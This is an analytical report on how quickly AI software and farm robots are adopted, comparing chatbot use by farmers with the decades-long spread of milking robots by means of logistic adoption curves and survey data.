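# Forecasting the gap between AI cognitive automation and robotic manipulation in agriculture

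## What is being compared and how a lag is measured

Agricultural automation is the transfer of farm and food work from people to machines and software. In the United States, the number of self-employed and family farmworkers fell from 7.60 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, and the number of hired workers fell from 2.33 million to 1.13 million, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor* page. Hired employment levelled off around 1990 and has risen slowly since 2010. By 1990, tractors and combines had taken over much of the work that suits wheels and blades, and a good part of the remaining work had to be done by hand.

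AI software has meanwhile improved fast at a different kind of work. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can draft a grower's spray schedule in under a minute, but the grower still needs a crew to pick the crop. Whether robots that handle food are years or decades behind software that handles information depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Information, movement and touch

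Cognitive automation means software doing work that consists of handling information, such as writing, analysis, planning or advice. On a farm, this could be a program that reads soil and weather data and recommends when to irrigate. Robotic manipulation means a machine grasping, moving, cutting or attaching to physical objects. The best-known farm example is the milking robot, a stall in which a robotic arm cleans a cow's teats and attaches the milking cups with no person present.

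Mobility is separate from both cognitive automation and manipulation. A self-steering tractor follows a line across a field and a drone photographs or sprays a crop, but neither has to take hold of a plant or an animal, so this report does not count their work as manipulation. A tally of "farm robots" that includes tractors and drones makes manipulation look more common than it is.

Robotics and AI are also separate fields that overlap. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and physically affect the world. Early robotic vacuum cleaners and remotely operated surgical robots fit that definition without using AI, while ChatGPT is AI but not a robot. Milking robots have been on sale since 1992, decades before the current generation of AI models. Some farm robots therefore did not need better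 AI, and better AI does not translate directly into better farm robots.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that machines easily acquire abilities people find hard, such as logic, but struggle with the perception and movement that come easily to a one-year-old. If this claim, known as Moravec's paradox, holds for agriculture, cognitive automation should reach any given share of a sector's work before robotic manipulation does. Adoption records can test that prediction.

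Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI, gives the fullest recent argument for the claim. The human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections something like 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have encoded human skills in the genome one by one. It could only shape the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. It shaped these most for seeing and moving, which are old skills that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Abstract reasoning is too recent to have been shaped as much, so humans are weaker competition for machines there. Erdil also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the wider the gap between the median person and the best person after equal training, the sooner AI should be able to do a task. He expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of research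 early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Fruit picking and meat trimming belong in the later group. Erdil calls this account speculative.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox, arguing that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly the ones where people and machines differ. This leaves out tasks that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), so the remaining tasks show a negative correlation whether or not one exists across all tasks. Narayanan also warns that anyone who takes comfort in the difficulty of robotics could be surprised, as computer vision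 was a standard illustration of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly improved object recognition.

The selection argument is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against the narrower claim about farms, which compares two specified bodies of work in one sector and doesn't require a sample of all possible tasks. The point about vision is harder to dismiss because it concerns how long a lag lasts. Another possible explanation for the lag is a shortage of robot training data, rather than evolution. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts the largest datasets for robot models at about a million episodes, each a record of one robot attempting one task. More money and time can reduce the lag if data is the main obstacle, but it could last much longer if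 the difficulty is matching what evolution produced over a billion years.

### The work that still needs hands

Milking, harvesting fresh fruit and vegetables, and cutting meat still rely heavily on manual work, though robots now do some of the milking. US statistics class meat plants as manufacturing, so the farm figures below exclude them.

American agriculture and its support services had 1.18 million wage and salary jobs in 2024, up 10% from 2010, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Crop, nursery and greenhouse labourers hold 44% of hired farm jobs, animal labourers 22% and farm equipment operators 17%. Wages and contract labour make up 12% of production expenses on the average farm, but 40% on fruit and nut farms and 42% in greenhouses and nurseries. For vegetables, an economist interviewed in The Packer's *Economists on the Labor Trends That Will Define the Future* puts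 labour at about 29% of operating costs. Orchard owners have much more to gain from replacing manual workers than grain farmers, who have little left to gain.

Much of this labour is foreign. In surveys from 2020 to 2022, 32% of American crop workers were US natives and 42% had no legal authorisation to work. The surveys exclude holders of the H-2A visa, which admits foreign workers for seasonal farm jobs of up to ten months, so the actual foreign share is higher. Employers have come to rely heavily on the visa. The government certified just over 48,000 H-2A positions in fiscal 2005 and 398,258 in fiscal 2025, the last full year in the U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2025). From October 2025 to June 2026 it certified 349,867, about 10% more than in the same nine months a year earlier, according to the department's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026).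 Some 81% of the positions certified in those nine months of 2025–26 were for crop, nursery and greenhouse labourers. Dairies also depend on foreign-born workers but mostly cannot use the visa, because cows need milking all year.

The Dutch pattern is similar. According to LTO's *Versnelling van robotisering in de land- en tuinbouw*, a position paper on speeding up robotisation from the main Dutch farmers' organisation, migrants make up roughly 50–70% of workers in field vegetables, 40–60% in fruit at peak season, and 60–70% in flower bulbs and in mushrooms. LTO estimates that robots could technically replace 134,400 full-time jobs in arable farming, field vegetables, fruit, bulbs, tree nurseries and mushrooms, a total that excludes greenhouses and dairy.

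That estimate covers only what is technically possible. On the technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in normal operation, LTO places fruit, field vegetables, bulbs and nurseries at 5 to 7, the stage of prototypes and field trials. LTO considers it realistic to reach 20% adoption within five years and 40% within ten, which would save 26,900 and then 53,800 jobs. Its goal is nearly twice that pace, at 50,000 jobs saved by 2030 and 100,000 by 2035. LTO asks for public co-financing in the same paper, so its numbers are better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

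### Two lags

Forecasters make errors when they confuse a new machine's development lag with its diffusion lag. The development lag is the time from the first working demonstration to the first lasting commercial sale. The diffusion lag is the time from that sale until the technology is used for half of the eligible output, meaning the output it could in principle serve.

Hybrid corn, the classic case in the economics of technology, had both a development lag and a diffusion lag. Donald F. Jones devised the practical form of the seed in 1917–18, and the first commercial sale came in 1925, so the development lag was about seven years. Farmers planted hybrids on only about 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933. The share passed half in the early 1940s, so the diffusion lag, measured from first sale to half of acreage, was a little under twenty years. By 1960 the share was 96.3%.

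The development lag can recur. Breeders had to produce separate hybrids for different growing areas, and *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) distinguished the delays in developing seed suited to an area and in seed companies entering it from the speed at which farmers there adopted the seed. Fruit picking is very similar. A robot that picks strawberries cannot necessarily pick peppers, and each crop may have its own development lag unless robots become much better at handling unfamiliar objects.

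### The choice of denominator

Adoption rates can be compared only if they are shares of the same thing. LTO writes that more than 85% of the roughly 15,000 Dutch dairy farms milk "fully automatically". The paper does not define the phrase, so the figure may include parlours in which a person still attaches the cups. LTO's 20% and 40% for the other sectors are shares of replaceable labour, not of farms, so they cannot go on the same chart as the dairy figure.

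A hypothetical region illustrates the size of the problem. It has 80 small dairy farms with 50 cows each and 20 large ones with 400 each. Half of the small farms buy milking robots and none of the large ones do. Each cow gives 8 tonnes of milk a year on a small farm and 10 on a large one. Milking with hand-attached machines takes 30 hours of labour per cow per year on a small farm and 15 on a large one.

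| Denominator | Total in the region | With robots | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Cows | 12,000 | 2,000 | 17% |
| Milk (tonnes a year) | 112,000 | 16,000 | 14% |
| Milking hours before robots | 240,000 | 60,000 | 25% |

All four rates are correct, so someone who wants to show that robots have arrived can quote 40%, and someone who doubts it can quote 14%. Hours can measure both desk work and hand work, whereas cows and tonnes can't measure what software does. But successful automation removes hours, so the denominator has to be the hours that people would need without the machine. Counting only the hours still worked would shrink the total as robots spread.

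### The logistic curve

Most technologies spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Griliches (1960) found this S-shape in hybrid corn and also in combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters, and reduced each curve to a date of beginning, a speed and a final level. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

S(t) is the adoption rate in year t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r sets the speed, and t0 is the year adoption reaches half of the ceiling. The common justification is contagion, in which a farmer is more likely to buy a machine when more neighbours own one, and growth slows as fewer farmers remain to be persuaded.

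S equals 0.1K when e^(−r(t − t0)) = 9, which happens ln(9)/r years before t0. By symmetry, S equals 0.9K the same number of years after t0. Rising from 10% to 90% of the ceiling therefore takes 2·ln(9)/r = ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r.

For an invented picking robot with a ceiling of K = 60% of the eligible crop, r = 0.2 and t0 = 2020, the passage takes 22 years, from 6% of the crop in 2009 to 54% in 2031. The diffusion lag ends in 2028, when the robot picks half of the eligible crop. If the ceiling were 45%, the robot would never pick half, so the lag would never end.

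The ceiling is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate from early data. Well before t0 the curve is almost a pure exponential, so doubling K and moving the midpoint ln(2)/r years later gives almost the same early figures. With r = 0.2, a technology with a 30% ceiling and a midpoint in 2020 stands at 3.6% in 2010, while one with a 60% ceiling and a midpoint in mid-2023 stands at 3.8%, a difference too small for a survey of farmers to detect. By 2040 they stand at about 29% and 58%. Milking robots are valuable evidence partly because their record is long enough for a fitted curve to give some information about the ceiling.

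### The gap

The gap between cognitive automation and robotic manipulation is the number of years between the dates when the two kinds of work in the same sector reach the same automated share. On a graph of share against time, it is the horizontal distance between the two curves. Economists compare countries in the same way, by calculating how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as another country uses it now.

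The length of the lag can depend heavily on the share at which it is measured. Suppose that cognitive automation on farms follows a logistic curve with a midpoint in 2027 and r = 0.6, that manipulation follows one with a midpoint in 2045 and r = 0.2, and that both have a ceiling of 100%. The gap in years at a share p is then 18 + ln(p/(1 − p)) × (1/0.2 − 1/0.6), where 18 is the number of years between the midpoints. This gives a gap of about 11 years at a share of 10%, 18 years at 50% and 25 years at 90%, so a gap reported without its share means little.

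A fair comparison also keeps the sector and country fixed, since Dutch dairies and Californian strawberry fields differ in wages and machines. It uses the same denominator for both technologies, preferably hours, and the same standard of use. A farm manager trying a chatbot once is comparable to a grower hosting a robot demonstration, but neither is comparable to a machine doing the job every day. The comparison should also allow for a negative gap, in which manipulation leads. This may be the case for milking, since robots were attaching milking cups on commercial farms long before farmers had language models.

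For most fresh crops, robots do not yet do even 10% of the picking, so the lag has no end date yet. If software was doing more than 10% of a sector's desk work in 2025 and robots are still doing less than 10% of its picking at the end of 2026, the gap is known only to be longer than a year, and any larger number is a forecast.

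## How fast AI software has spread, in offices and on farms

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, came out in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users a year later (Brady, 2023). In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) counted more than 800 million. The total had passed 900 million by late February 2026, according to CTV News, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. The September figure is for weekly users "in all", so it may include people who use only OpenAI's other products.

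ChatGPT added roughly 30 million users a month between late 2023 and late 2025, and OpenAI's count has risen at about the same pace since. Adding a steady number of users each month is typical of the middle of an S-curve. About one person in seven worldwide now uses the company's products each week. Many of them are students or people asking everyday questions, such as what to make for dinner, so the count is a poor measure of how much work the software does.

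### Businesses by sector

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main American source, goes out to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

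The bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI "in any business function", which includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. About 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025 under the old wording (Federal Reserve, 2026), and 17–20% were using it from December onward under the new wording. Some of that apparent doubling must come from the change in wording.

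Canada kept the narrow wording in its survey and has a cleaner series. The share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months rose from 6.1% in spring 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), which is based on 9,251 responses. A logistic curve through the first and last points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate of 0.65 per year and takes nearly seven years to go from 10% to 90%. But 40% of Canadian businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If they never adopt it, the ceiling is 60%, and going from 10% to 90% of that ceiling takes about six years.

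Most official statistics leave farms out. The U.S. Census Bureau's business survey excludes crop and animal production, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). In the European Union, business use of AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal, but the list of sectors surveyed in 2024 starts with manufacturing and so leaves out farms, according to Eurostat notes reprinted by EU Reporter. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists agriculture among the lagging sectors based on the American survey, in which "agriculture" can only mean forestry, fishing and firms that sell services to farms.

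Canada's survey covers farms, which it groups with forestry, fishing and hunting. Among these businesses, 4.5% used AI in 2026, the lowest rate of any sector, up from 1.8% a year earlier according to Statistics Canada (2025). The rate for all Canadian businesses had already passed 4.5% by spring 2024, so by this measure the sector is more than two years behind. The survey's narrow question probably exaggerates the gap, since a farmer who asks a chatbot to explain a loan agreement may not count that as using AI to produce goods.

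### Surveys of farmers

Private surveys of farmers give much higher rates, and their results differ. Bushel (2026), which sells software to the grain trade, found that 14% of more than 1,400 American and Canadian farmers were using AI tools on their farms, though AgWeb's *Farm Business In 2026* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 1,358. The consulting firm McKinsey interviewed 5,500 farmers worldwide between April and July 2026 for its *Global Farmer Insights* and found that 17% used generative AI, which produces text or images, for farm-related tasks.

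The marketing agency MorganMyers surveyed 166 producers and got far higher figures. Three-quarters had used tools like ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations, according to AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026). Reports of the survey differ on weekly use. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* puts it at 48% of all respondents, while AgWired puts it at nearly half of those who had ever tried the tools, or about 36% of all respondents. Even a perfectly random sample of 166 would have a margin of error of about eight points.

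A fourth measure covers workers, including employees. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) track Americans aged 18 to 64 who work in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting by asking, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

| Source | Who answered | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses with employees, farming and related sectors | Producing goods or delivering services, past 12 months | 4.5% |
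| Bushel | US and Canadian farmers | AI tools on the farm today | 14% |
| McKinsey | Farmers worldwide | Generative AI for farm tasks | 17% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers, farming and related sectors | Generative AI for the job | 34.8% |
| Iowa Capital Dispatch | 166 US producers | General AI tools, weekly or more | 48% |
| AgWired | The same 166 producers | Ever used for the farm | 75% |

The workers' series has not grown. It was 38.1% in July 2024 and 34.8% in April 2026, and in between it fell to 27% and recovered to 37% within two quarters. With about 150 respondents a quarter, random error alone would produce jumps of that size, so the survey could miss a modest rise or fall. The survey is also online, so it probably reaches few of the field workers who make up much of the hired workforce.

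The best available estimate is that 14–17% of farmers use AI in the ordinary running of the farm, because Bushel and McKinsey have the largest samples of farmers and their results are similar. This range may be a little low, since some farmers may use AI inside their farm-management software without calling it AI. In a 2025 study by the seed and pesticide company Syngenta, also described by Iowa Capital Dispatch, most farmers found AI in agriculture "distant and alien" but were comfortable with the term "digital farming".

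### Why software spreads faster than machines

A manufacturer has to build, ship and repair every robot it sells, while a chatbot's developer pays to train the model once and after that pays only for the computing behind each answer.

Most farmers also own the necessary equipment. In 2025, 82% of American farms had a smartphone and 85% had internet access, according to USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). Neither share had changed since 2023, so any spread of AI on farms in those years did not require new devices.

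Most users pay nothing for AI software. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Farmers are more willing to pay, but only 4% of McKinsey's respondents did, while 17% used the tools. Machinery purchases depend on farm income. In the same survey, 16% of farmers named equipment among the first things they would cut when margins tighten, and 36% expected to fund it first once profits recover. Commodity prices have fallen since 2021–22 while costs have stayed high, so farmers are putting off purchases, which would slow sales of even a good new machine.

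A grower whose berries ripen over six weeks can also try a picking robot only during those weeks, and if the gripper bruises the fruit, the next trial on that farm is a year away. A chatbot user who gets a bad answer can rephrase the question immediately, and when the developer improves the model, every user gets the new version at once.

But farmers can abandon free software without losing money. A dairy that has bought a milking robot uses it every day, because it has cows to milk and a loan to repay. A farmer who tried a chatbot in January and hasn't opened it since still counts among the 75% who have used one.

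### Trying a tool and handing over the work

In the MorganMyers survey, 75% of respondents have tried AI, but only between 36% and 48% use it weekly. Only 24% at least somewhat trust its recommendations about their business, and 45% are uncomfortable with letting it influence real decisions. In McKinsey's much larger sample, 6% named generative AI or AI search as a trusted source for decisions, while 56% named agronomists as a top influence on what they buy.

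Farmers mostly use AI tools for office work. Among the larger farms in Bushel's survey that use AI, half apply it to business or financial analysis and a quarter to yield prediction or agronomy. Research and drafting were the most common uses among the MorganMyers respondents, at 49%. In most of these cases the software prepares material that the farmer checks before deciding, so the cognitive automation covers only part of the task.

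Offices are further along, but the pattern is similar. AI tools have spread a long way in three years without yet replacing many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on a special round of the American business survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 18% of firms used AI in some business function. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms adopt more. Among the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

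The software's inability to do the work is no longer the main cause. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

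If those two scores lay on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, r would be about 3 a year, compared with 0.65 for business use in Canada, though two points are a weak basis for a curve. Still, software's ability to complete whole projects has recently grown several times faster than firms' use of it, which leaves a lot of work that software could do but does not.

### Chatbots and milking robots on one scale

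"A farmer used a chatbot" and "a robot milked the herd" are both statements about adoption, but the robot has done nearly all of a job and the chatbot may have written one email. To put them on the same scale, multiply the adoption rate by depth:

W = A × d

W is the share of all the hours in a kind of work that the technology takes over. A is the share of all the hours that are on farms using the technology, and d is the fraction of the work that those farms hand over to it.

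None of the farmer surveys measures d, the share of their desk work that users hand over to software. For software to do 10% of farm desk work, d would have to be 71% if A is Bushel's 14%, 29% if A is the 34.8% from the workers' survey, and 21% if A is the 48% from MorganMyers. Bushel's rate is a share of farmers, so it understates A if large farms use AI more and have more desk work. Among American firms, weighting by employment raises the rate of AI use from 18% to 32%. The same adjustment would raise Bushel's 14% to about 25% and lower the required d to 40%.

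A d of 0.4 seems too high for farmers, who mostly use AI for drafting and analysis and mostly don't trust its advice. A more reasonable guess is 0.1. At that value, software does between 1.4% and 4.8% of farm desk work, depending on which survey is used for A. The share has probably not reached 10%, so the gap at 10%, as defined in the previous section, does not yet have a starting date.

AI may well do more than 10% of the desk work in large offices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 60–70%, weighted by employment, among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The share would reach about 10% if the firms using AI handed over about 15% of their desk work. Comparing those firms with fruit farms would therefore show a much longer lag than comparing desk work with hand work on the same farms.

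For a milking robot, d is far higher. Someone still has to fetch reluctant cows and clean the machine, but if the robot takes over 80% of the milking hours, one dairy with robots counts for as much as eight equally large farms with chatbots. Robots on 6% of dairies would then do as large a share of the milking as chatbots do of the desk work when 48% of farms use them. In any country where robots milk more than 6% of the herd, robotic manipulation would be ahead of cognitive automation.

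Fresh fruit is different because robots pick so little of it. If their share is close to zero, the apparent gap is A and the gap in work done is A × d, so only a fraction d of the apparent gap remains. For example, if 48% of farmers use AI every week, robots pick almost no strawberries, and d = 0.1, the apparent gap of about 48 percentage points shrinks to about five in work done.

That small difference could grow quickly, because d can rise without anyone buying anything. If farm desk work were about as hard for software as the projects in the *Remote Labor Index*, farms that already use AI could hand over about 41% of it. With A at 25%, software would then do about 10% of all farm desk work with no new users. The work done by fruit-picking robots can't grow this way, because most growers don't own one, and a grower who wants one has to wait for a manufacturer to build it.

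## Milking robots since 1992

Dairy farmers have been able to buy a robot that does their main manual job, milking, since 1992, while fruit growers still can't buy one that does theirs. Dairy farmers' purchases since then show how fast robotic manipulation spreads on farms once a machine is on sale, and how accurate the industry's forecasts have been.

### One milking, step by step

Most milking robots are box robots, in which one cow at a time stands in a stall with a robotic arm beside her. McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, and Peña-Lévano, Burney and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming*, describe nearly the same sequence:

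1. The cow walks to the stall, usually when she chooses, and a reader picks up the sensor on her collar. The gate opens only if she is due for milking.
2. A feeder gives her a portion of concentrate, an energy-rich feed. This is her main reason for coming.
3. Lasers, cameras or ultrasound sensors locate the four teats in three dimensions.
4. Brushes or a cleaning cup wash the teats, which also prompts the cow to let down her milk.
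5. The arm attaches four cups, one to each teat.
6. Sensors measure how much milk each quarter of the udder gives, and also its temperature and conductivity, which can reveal an infection.
7. The cups come off, the machine disinfects the teats and the gate opens. The cow goes back to the herd, or to a separate pen if she needs attention.

One robotic milking box handles 50 to 70 cows. Cows that choose when to be milked average about three milkings a day, so the arm performs 150 to 210 milkings daily.

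### Why milking came early

A milking robot stands still and the cow comes to it, whereas a picking robot has to drive along a row and look for fruit among the leaves. A specialist quoted in the Dutch magazine *Veeteelt* (Poppe, 2025) says that farmers lure cows to the robot with concentrated feed, and that this partly determines how efficiently the robot works.

Mistakes also do little harm. If the arm fails to attach the cups after several attempts, the machine lets the cow out and she can come back later. In strawberry picking, by contrast, a crushed berry is worth nothing. The same cow also returns several times a day with the same udder, and a 1988 prototype from the equipment maker Gascoigne Melotte used this by working from known teat positions, according to *Vallen en opstaan* (Rijnsburger, 2020), a history of the technology.

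Cows need milking every day of the year, so a milking robot is rarely idle. Rijnsburger describes a three-stall robot on a Dutch farm that had done nearly two million milkings in 16 years, or more than 300 a day.

Farmers can also rebuild the barn around the machine, with gates that steer cows past it. This doesn't help where cows spend their days in distant fields. In Dairy Global's *Milking automation is gaining popularity* (2015), a manager at the manufacturer GEA said box robots were a poor fit for New Zealand, Australia and Ireland because the pasture is often far from the barn.

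### From prototype to working product

In 1983, Rinke Oenema and Roelof Middel, teachers at a farm school in the Dutch province of Friesland, were the first to milk a cow automatically, using a machine they had developed with their students. Vicon and Gascoigne Melotte demonstrated prototypes within a week of each other in 1988. Both hoped to be selling robots by 1990, but neither was. Vicon withdrew, and its managers bought the project and founded Prolion. With its partner Manus, the new company launched the first robot on the market, the Miros, in 1992. Lely, now the market leader, showed a prototype of its Astronaut that year but did not start selling it until 1995.

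The development lag was therefore nine years if it ended with the Miros, or twelve if it ended with the Astronaut. The Astronaut is the better endpoint because Manus dropped the Miros in 2002, while Lely has kept selling successive versions of the Astronaut.

The early machines often could not find the teats. Prolion's were the worst, because they used ultrasound to find the right front teat and needed it as a reference for the others. When a robot broke down, the cows went unmilked, and mechanics with little experience of such machines spent days and nights on the farms. Many farmers fetched cows to the robot all day, so the cows got used to waiting for the farmer. Within a few years, some owners wrote off an investment of €150,000–200,000 and went back to an ordinary milking parlour. In 2004 a new detection system with a laser and a camera solved many of the attachment problems, but by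 then many farmers had chosen another brand.

About 800 milking robots were working worldwide in 2000, according to Feenstra (2022) in *Dertig jaar melkrobot*, and Rijnsburger puts the number in the Netherlands at about 400. The Dutch total rose by only 80 in 2004, so anyone fitting a curve that year would have had good reason to expect milking robots to remain a niche product. Sales grew rapidly from 2005, and the Dutch total rose by 640 in 2009. Of the at least fifteen brands that had entered the market, five were left in 2022.

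### The record by country

Lely and DeLaval estimate that there were about 80,000 milking robots worldwide by 2022, a hundred times as many as in 2000, which is growth of 23% a year. At 60 cows each, they could milk 4.8 million cows, roughly ten times as many as Denmark has. McFadden and Raff cite just over 35,000 robots for 2017, which implies that growth slowed from about 25% a year before then to 18% a year afterward.

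The Nordic countries have the best long record. Three Danish farms started using milking robots in 1996, and by the end of 2014 the five countries had 4,293 robot farms, which made up 16.3% of dairy farms and produced 28.7% of the milk (Sigurdsson, Justesen and colleagues, *Development of AMS in the Nordic countries between 1996 and 2014*, 2015). By the end of 2020, robot farms made up 31% of dairy farms and produced 38% of the milk (Dairy Global, *Nordic region*, 2022).

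Measuring adoption by share of farms rather than share of milk changes its growth rate as well as its level. A logistic curve through those two dates, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate r of 0.14 a year for farms and 0.07 for milk. In 2014 the average robot farm had 91 cows and the average farm without robots had 46. By 2020 robot farms had only slightly more cows than the average farm, so much of the growth since 2014 has probably been on smaller farms. Norway, where the average herd was 21 cows in 2014, went from 1,376 robot farms to 2,453 between 2014 and 2020.

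Danish herds are much larger, and growth in robotic milking stopped in Denmark after the 2008 financial crisis. The number of robot farms even fell in 2012. Sigurdsson and colleagues suggest that fast parlours and rotary platforms appeal more to farmers as their herds grow. Growth has since resumed. In July 2025 robots milked 37.1% of the herds and 31.1% of the cows in the national milk-recording scheme, according to SEGES (2025), a Danish farm research and advisory organisation. A year later the figures were 40.1% and 33.6%, according to SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026).

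| Place and date | Farms with robots | Share of farms | Share of cows | Share of milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries, end of 2014 | 4,293 | 16.3% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Nordic countries, end of 2020 | – | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Denmark, July 2025 | 669 | 37.1% | 31.1% | – |
| Denmark, July 2026 | 707 | 40.1% | 33.6% | – |
| Netherlands, July 2018 | 4,117 | 23.5% | – | – |
| Netherlands, 2023 | 4,729 | 33.2% | – | – |
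| United States, 2016 | – | 1% | – | 4% |
| United States, 2021 | – | 4% | – | 6% |

Robots have not reached half of the farms, cows or milk in any row of the table. Counting from 1995, the diffusion lag for milking robots is already more than thirty years and still growing, compared with less than twenty for hybrid corn.

### The Dutch share and the farms that closed

The Dutch figures come from KOM, a foundation that oversees the maintenance of milking equipment. In 2018 it counted 4,117 farms with milking robots (Booij, 2018, *Meer interesse grote bedrijven voor automatisch melken*), or 23.5% of the country's nearly 17,500 dairy farms (Melkvee, 2018, *Populariteit melkrobot blijft toenemen*). In 2023, 9,510 of 14,239 farms used conventional equipment (Mons, 2024, *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*), and the other 4,729, or 33.2%, had robots.

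The share of farms with milking robots rose by 9.7 percentage points, but the number of robot farms rose by only 612, or 15%, while the total number of farms fell by 19%. If no farms had closed, the 4,729 robot farms would have been 27.0% of the total, so closures account for 6.2 of the 9.7 points. Calculating the two changes in the opposite order attributes 5.4 points to closures. Either way, more than half of the rise came from farms without robots closing.

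Farm closures account for nearly all of the recent rise in the share of Dutch dairy farms with milking robots. There were 4,723 robot farms in May 2022, according to Melkvee's *Voor het eerst meer melkrobotbedrijven dan visgraat melkstallen* (2022), only six fewer than in 2023. Melkvee reports that Statistics Netherlands counted 13,900 dairy farms in 2024, 2.6% fewer than the year before. If closures continued at that pace and the number of robot farms stayed the same, half of Dutch dairy farms would have robots by about 2039.

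This standstill is hard to see in sales figures. Dutch farmers had 670 robots installed, renovated or added in 2019, but the number in use rose by only about 250, according to Melkvee's *73 procent nieuwe melksystemen is robot*. Many of the rest replaced machines that had worn out after about 15 years.

Given KOM's counts, LTO's figure of more than 85% of dairy farms milking "fully automatically" cannot refer to robots alone. LTO's *Sectorfiche Melkvee*, a later draft, reports that over 90% of farms with more than 80 cows use robots. But 2,367 of the 4,117 robot farms in 2018 had a single box, enough for about 70 cows, so only about 1,750 were likely to have more than 80. If those 1,750 made up 90% of all farms with more than 80 cows, the Netherlands would have fewer than 2,000 such farms, which is hardly possible when the average herd is 110.

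### A curve through two points

With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic formula can be rewritten as ln(S/(1 − S)) = r(t − t0), so two observations are enough to find r. The Dutch shares are 23.5% in July 2018 and 33.2% at about the end of 2023, five and a half years later:

r = [ln(0.332/0.668) − ln(0.235/0.765)] / 5.5 = (−0.70 + 1.18) / 5.5 ≈ 0.087 a year

At that speed, going from 10% to 90% of farms takes 4.4/0.087, or about 50 years (46 if the second count is dated to the middle of 2023). The curve reaches half of all farms around the end of 2031, close to what Feenstra reported in 2022 as the general expectation, that more than half would be reached within ten years.

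A fit this thin is very fragile. If the first share were one point too high and the second one point too low, the passage from 10% to 90% would take 41 years, and with the errors reversed it would take 63. The ceiling matters even more. All the curves in this table pass exactly through both points:

| Assumed ceiling | r | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Robots on half of all farms | Share in 2010 | Share in 2040 |
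|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 50 | 2031 | 14% | 67% |
| 60% | 0.12 | 37 | 2035 | 13% | 54% |
| 40% | 0.22 | 20 | never | 8% | 40% |

*Automatische melksystemen krijgen steeds meer de overhand* (van der Aa, 2021) gives KOM figures showing that 2,252 farms, about 12% of the total, had milking robots ten years earlier. This rules out the 40% ceiling and fits 60% a little better than 100%.

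New installations give a separate estimate of the ceiling. Van der Aa's *Melkrobot op plaats één van meest voorkomende melksystemen* reports that 79% of systems newly delivered or renovated in 2022 were robots. If KOM counts each box as a system, then out of every 100 systems, the 79 robots are enough for about 51 farms, because robot farms have 1.56 boxes on average, and the other 21 systems are parlours on 21 farms. If a robot lasts 15 years and a parlour 22, the age of the parlour that one farmer in Booij's article replaced, these installation rates would maintain 51 × 15 = 765 robot farms for every 21 × 22 = 462 parlour farms. Robots would then settle at about 62% of farms, or 55% if parlours last 30 years.

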